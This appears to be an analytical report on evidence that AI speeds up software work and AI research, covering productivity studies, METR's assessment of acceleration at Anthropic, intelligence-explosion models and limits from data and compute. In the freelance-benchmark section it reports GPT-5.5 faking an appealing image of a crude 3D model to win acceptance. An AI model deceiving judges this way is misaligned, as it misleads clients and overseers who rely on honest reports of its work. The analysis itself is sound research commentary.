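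So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There are signs of a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not be able to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

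Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial. By December 2026, even the newest was more than 15 months old. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for frontier models. The result is good evidence that high scores on biology tests overstated how much models could help beginners in 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how much they can help now.

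### A company that tried to double its output

Observational studies can follow more people and newer models, but the people choose how much AI to use. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for others to check, and merging adds those changes to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026.

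The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it placed no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

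The developers do not seem to have simply gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The data can't show what the added code was worth to the company.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the estimate for older projects doesn't rule out zero effect. This difference may partly explain the slowdown found in METR's trial, where developers worked on mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

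The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests there was no sudden drop in quality. But that measure would not reveal slower damage, such as a program that nobody at the company fully understands any more.

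### Why much more code means only slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the extra work through later stages of software development. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, using data from more than 100,000 users of GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

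| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak link" model. Each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before, X, with human effort, H. From their data they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, for simplicity, the output of a stage is

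Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Suppose X, human effort (H) and output (Y) all start at 1. If AI doubles X while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI increases X tenfold, output rises by 26%, and increasing X further can't raise it beyond that. If this output then goes into another stage of the same kind, that stage's output rises by at most 10%. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, check it, and take responsibility for releasing it.

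Sceptics can take this result as evidence that AI models are still narrow, since a general intelligence would do the checking and deciding as well. Believers can answer that firms have not yet reorganised their work around the models, and that a human who must approve every release will slow down any system, however capable. The company that He and colleagues describe had begun to hand over checking too, so the bottleneck can at least move. Under the model, output could rise abruptly after years of disappointing figures if AI took over the last human stages.

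Customers' uptake of new software may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people take time to find the good ones. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may lie.

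### Paid freelance work

The studies so far measure people working with AI, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can do a whole paid job alone. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

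The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of the increase. The newer agents also had over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. If Fable 5 spent its full budget of $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. The client would also have to check all the results to find the acceptable ones.

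Finding flaws in AI work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of the work from GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. Judging design is different from judging code, but the result is a reason for caution at companies that let AI review what AI has written.

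The results also raise a problem for METR's time horizon, which assumes that jobs are harder for AI if they take people longer. Agents were no less likely to succeed on the projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some jobs that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, which probably raises the agents' scores. But it also leaves out some programming, which they are good at. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and largely self-contained.

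To get closer to a real job, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked them by the standards they apply to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that there were 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. An earlier attempt by a colleague had failed on every task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these newer models still did not meet the standard for an employee, even though they lead Epoch's own capabilities index. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but the gap between the models' standing on the index and their performance on staff tasks is hard to dismiss.

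### Firms and young workers

Data on the whole economy are the weakest evidence of what models can do, because they also depend on habits, prices and management. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large firms are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

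Slow profits are weak evidence against the technology. He and colleagues point out that large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and taught new skills. But a system that could do nearly all intellectual work should need much less of this adjustment, since a firm could assign it a job much as it would a new employee.

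The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement of workers. They did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The usual objection is that programming and similar occupations hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, so young applicants might have struggled even without AI. If AI is the cause, the loss of those jobs would be serious for the people affected, but it would not show that AI can do their senior colleagues' work, because beginners' tasks are often the easiest to specify and check.

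Demand for freelancers is also changing. *Work at the Frontier*, by OpenAI and Upwork, describes larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies stand to benefit from that finding, but it fits the weak-link model, in which cheaper AI output makes the human part of a job more valuable.

### Discoveries and who gets the credit

Case reports are the weakest study design because they have no comparison group, but they can show that something is possible. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one stated in the manuscript and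 that nobody had proved it before.

If experts confirm that even one of these results is correct and new, the forum post's challenge has been met. Judging how dependable the model is would also require knowing how many problems it attempted, because 722 manuscripts from 1,000 attempts would indicate much greater ability than 722 from 100,000. A low success rate matters less in mathematics, where software can discard failed proofs, than in fields where testing each idea means paying for an experiment.

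Nearly all reports of this kind are subject to selection bias. Companies announce successes, and customers seldom write about an afternoon wasted on a model's bad suggestion. A collection of impressive cases therefore does not show whether a model is brilliant most of the time or only occasionally, because even an occasionally brilliant model would produce many such cases if it had many millions of users.

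It can also be unclear what the model contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have identified the importance of other people's work, recombined it, or only repeated it. These are very different achievements, and telling them apart would require a full record of what every researcher had given the model, and when.

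## Inside the companies: how far AI speeds up AI research

AI companies keep detailed records of the code their models write, the experiments they run and the test scores of models nobody outside the company has seen. The self-improvement claim depends largely on these records. Until November 2026, the public had little more than the companies' own summaries of them.

### What the companies count

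Anthropic has published the most figures. According to Tom's Hardware, it was reporting by June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as they used to, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

A rough calculation shows how large the overstatement could be. Suppose research output is the square root of the amount of code written times the amount of other work done, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, so that the two count equally. If researchers produce eight times as many lines of code and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold and output doubles. If half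 of that code is also of little use, output rises by only 41%. An eightfold increase in lines of code is therefore consistent with research output rising by 41% or nearly tripling, before counting any help AI gives with the other work.

Anthropic also tests its models internally. On its hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. That is a large gain, but a program's speed is easy to measure, so one would expect AI to master this kind of research work early. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

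A newer Anthropic measure is the share of its research that Claude "leads". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its own models had made the ratings. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than 26%, because if the work it leads is mainly routine experiments, people may still make nearly all the decisions that determine whether the next model is better.

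OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Pachocki, write that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

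Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Both samples are small, and companies now have better models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even public models' research abilities were becoming harder to measure.

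### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to their models for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

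According to Mowshowitz, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in different kinds of training, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and records crediting progress to particular employees. METR also interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

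The result depends partly on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding the newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise continued at its old pace.

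Overall, METR judges, based partly on evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff did not fully agree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

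METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large role at the start.

According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, part of the public case for crediting AI is that the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work. One said that the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is believable, though in this account people still supply the ideas and Claude tries them out.

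METR heard that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

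It also looked for anything likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms to discover. It found no significant obstacle, but it is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material.

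Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because if a few research methods explain the acceleration, publishing them would help every competitor go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said they also protect commercial secrets. The redacted pages do not contain decisive proof. METR says much of the evidence in them had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together.

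### Other explanations for the steeper line

| Estimate | Pace compared with the past | What it assumes or includes |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.4 times | Mythos was a one-off jump from a larger training run |
| dprkay | 1.63 times | Mythos was a jump, and progress also speeded up afterwards |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | No data from the newest internal models |
| METR, from test scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Includes those models |
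| METR, overall | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Includes the redacted evidence |

The strongest objection Rodriguez says she has seen comes from Toby Ord, who argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run. Such runs usually bring a single jump in ability, and a jump in the middle of a short period makes the whole line look steeper. Without that jump, Ord reads the scores as showing progress 1.4 times as fast. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well.

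METR's finding about compute doesn't fully answer this. A company's training compute can grow at a steady average rate over several years even if its largest runs come at intervals, and the measured year happened to include a new class of model. Earlier in 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raised the same suspicion. It suggested that the jump might be temporary and that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its internal tests. But METR, unlike Ord, saw the compute figures. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

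Ord's 1.4 lies within METR's own range, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. It still affects what to expect next, because a jump that comes from a larger model does not produce further jumps. Anthropic would have to pay for a still larger model to get another.

Anthropic's acceleration may instead be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public capabilities index also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

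METR's public argument leaves room for doubt that automation is now the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports that a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. Yet according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's steeper line also stayed steep, and it began without much help from AI. To show that automation is the main cause, METR would have to trace recent improvements to work that researchers couldn't have done in time without AI. It may have done so, since it saw records of who had contributed what, but the public cannot tell.

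METR also found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. That fits nostalgebraist's account of a company catching up. Another possible explanation, according to METR, is that Anthropic had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to try to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced by it.

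METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and sets of tests and models, and almost every version gave a pace about twice the old one. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas notes that the results vary more across these choices than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests.

All these estimates are limited by the AECI, which measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The index may also understate the change. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

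### Anthropic's own threshold

For Anthropic, the difference between 1.9 and 2 has practical consequences. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the July 2026 version has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
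2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to be monitoring its own AI development closely and to have made its models much harder to steal.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

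In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident of this than before, because its best models were nearing full marks on its most concrete tests. METR later read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported. According to Rodriguez, METR got a speedup factor of 1.97 from the private data, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had given publicly.

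The estimate of 1.97 was just below the threshold of 2, but it was too uncertain for anyone to say whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Readers of the public report would not have guessed how close the estimate was.

Part of the discrepancy may come from two different comparisons. METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while the statement reported by Benzinga compares the present pace with what it would be today without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then correctly deny that AI had doubled its pace, even though the pace had doubled mainly because of AI. (If research ideas have become harder to find, the pace without AI might have fallen below the old one, and AI's contribution would be larger.) Anthropic's policy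 uses the comparison with the past, so this distinction does not keep Anthropic below the policy's threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said the same in a later filing for its share offering, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

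Anthropic has reasons both to play up and to play down its progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept the plan will welcome signs of acceleration. But crossing the threshold also brings expensive security duties and attention from regulators, so a company could benefit from announcing rapid progress while staying just short of it. Anthropic's later admission therefore deserves more weight than its August denial.

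### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Her calculation has three steps.

The first concerns effective compute, which grows with both computing power and better software. Suppose that, before AI helped, computing power contributed *c* to the yearly growth rate and software contributed *s*. To double the total while computing power grows as before, software progress has to speed up by a factor *k*:

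2(c + s) = c + ks, so k = 2 + c/s

*k* is 3 if software and computing power used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if computing power contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Next, software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, in the form

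software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute on its old path, tripling software progress requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement takes more work, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra's estimate for today rises to roughly tenfold. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more help than having ten times as many researchers, because they would duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

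The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the starting figures. The table applies the first two steps to different speed-ups, with software and computing power contributing equally at the start. The last column gives labour a weight of 70% instead of 50%.

| Overall pace | Required pace of software progress | Labour speed-up (50% weight) | Labour speed-up (70% weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
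| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 10 times |

If Ord is right about the scores and AI caused the whole 1.4-fold speed-up, AI may have made researchers about three times as fast. If the pace has instead doubled and AI accounts for METR's figure of 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 times its old level without AI. AI would then have raised software progress from 1.4 to 3 times its old rate, a factor of about 2.1, which requires 4.6 times as much labour.

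Experiment compute is another weak point. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also change how much computing power it gives to experiments. If Anthropic's experiments now get twice the computing power they would have had on the old trend, the labour speed-up falls from ninefold to 4.5-fold.

The square-root formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. This is not true in the weak-link formula that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software production, where a ceiling of 26% means that no amount of AI help could triple software progress. AI research may not work like ordinary software development, since a clever researcher can often design a smaller experiment. But if the two are similar, something other than faster researchers must explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

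Cotra finds support for her tenfold estimate in Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This is strikingly close to Cotra's figure, but the match is probably weak support for it. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

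Informed sceptics have nevertheless changed their minds. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, Mowshowitz reports. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. He relied on the same redacted report as everyone else, so his new view is not separate evidence, but he had publicly committed himself to the opposite view.

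### What a self-sustaining loop would need

A company can use AI to double its pace of research and then stay there. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues call the result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Contributors to their September 2026 paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

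They concentrate on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

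Whether that workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, usually defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the AI workforce grows in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of total effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer and progress gradually slows. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

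Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of research would rise tenfold within about 18 months. AI would then make as much progress in about five weeks as is made in a year today. The estimates come from limited data on human researchers. They apply only once AI does all the work, so they don't describe Anthropic, where people still direct most of the research.

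The biggest uncertainty is how much computing power useful experiments need. Chan and colleagues note that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if these experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Results from very small models, like those of Lourie and colleagues, give some hope that small experiments can replace large ones, but nobody knows how far this works for new ideas at the largest scale. A full training run can also take three months or more, which allows only about four a year if each must wait for the last. Companies can avoid part of this delay by continuing to improve a model after pre-training.

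Data could also run short, though this is less of a problem for AI research than for biology. An agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, so the work produces its own data. It is harder to assess how much the tasks that AI can't do would slow research. If people still have to do one essential step, such as deciding which direction is worth a year of computing power, research can go only as fast as they can do that step.

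Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. METR's assessment, published two months later, gives some reason to think the gap has narrowed, but it does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's scores began rising faster at one point and have since followed a roughly straight line, whereas a self-sustaining process should keep making the line steeper. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, but a few months of data are not enough to distinguish a lasting trend from the effect of one or two good models.

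The self-improvement claim also requires AI to find what is still missing for AGI, and faster progress on checkable tasks might not achieve that. Suppose AGI needs a way for models to learn from months of experience on a job. Anthropic could double its pace on the AECI every year without finding one, because that kind of learning hardly raises a model's score on the index. But if researchers can test ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one, they are more likely to find the right one, even if every idea is their own. The published evidence makes it quite plausible that AI can help researchers in this way. It is much less informative about whether AI could find the right idea without them, and Anthropic's 26% doesn't distinguish a new idea from a well-run experiment.

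Chan and colleagues say outsiders can't estimate *r* properly without knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research. If a company spent ever more on AI that does research and its progress kept accelerating while its experiment budget grew no faster than before, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be strong. If progress sped up only when the experiment budget did, the supply of chips and electricity would determine how fast research advances.

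## Physical and financial limits: data, chips, power and money

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more and better chips and training for longer. The scale-alone claim depends on that growth continuing until the missing abilities appear. The other two claims could hold with slower growth, but researchers, human or automated, still need computing power to test their ideas.

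The largest training run of publicly known size produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some later runs, such as Astra's, were probably larger, but the companies have not published the figures.

### How much text is left

Under the Chinchilla recipe, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates how long the public web can supply enough text.

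One estimate multiplies the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page to get about 510 trillion tokens, although the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text is good enough to train on, and that training on the same text several times can make it worth up to five times as much. That leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. When the estimate was made, the largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. On those trends, developers would use up the stock in about 2028 (range 2026 to 2032), with a training run of roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

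The forecast still looks reasonable. A run of that size is a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. If training runs grow fivefold a year, that increase takes 2.9 years, until the spring of 2028. The date may be somewhat later because developers now spend part of their compute on reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that companies would reach the limit about a year sooner if they train small models on extra text to make them cheap to run.

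Other human sources of data wouldn't postpone the limit by much. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously compromise users' privacy. All the video on the web amounts to about 1,350 trillion tokens, less than three times the indexed text. Ten million people typing full-time could write 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

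Models can also write training data themselves, and most hopes of getting more data rest on this. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. But models trained repeatedly on such output tend to produce more uniform and less realistic results, although mixing in human text helps. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed overall but promising in mathematics, programming and games, where software can discard wrong answers. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone.

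RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with a way of marking the result, extend the same idea. One example is a copy of a software project with its automatic tests. The model's own attempts supply the training data, so developers run short of good tasks and reliable marking before they run short of text. This may be why 2026 models did much better in mathematics than in legal work. Models may also learn little from generated tasks beyond the tasks' format, as Inkling 2 Small's results on the ARC tests suggest.

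In 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. That seems about right for work that a program can check. The risk looks higher for other intellectual work, because nobody has shown that generated data can replace human text there.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030. Epoch AI expects power to be the first constraint, then chip manufacturing capacity. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Developers need to increase the compute in their largest run only threefold a year to reach that level by the end of 2030. If they keep up the current fivefold pace, they will reach it in the spring of 2029 and then need more compute than Epoch AI thinks likely to be available.

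Companies have since built impressive capacity, though not yet enough to sustain fivefold annual growth for long. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million US homes. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while capacity grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of total capacity nearly doubles every year.

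Developers have some room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But if OpenAI's share doubled every year, it would need the entire world's supply by about the end of 2028. Before then, either the supply has to grow faster or training runs have to grow more slowly.

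Training runs also cannot keep getting longer, because a developer that trains for too long risks finishing behind a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Prices already suggest a shortage of AI chips. The cost of renting them used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Memory may also be a bottleneck, because AI processors need a fast type that only a few firms make. One of them, SK Hynix, raised $26.5 billion on the stock market in July, but a new memory plant takes years to build.

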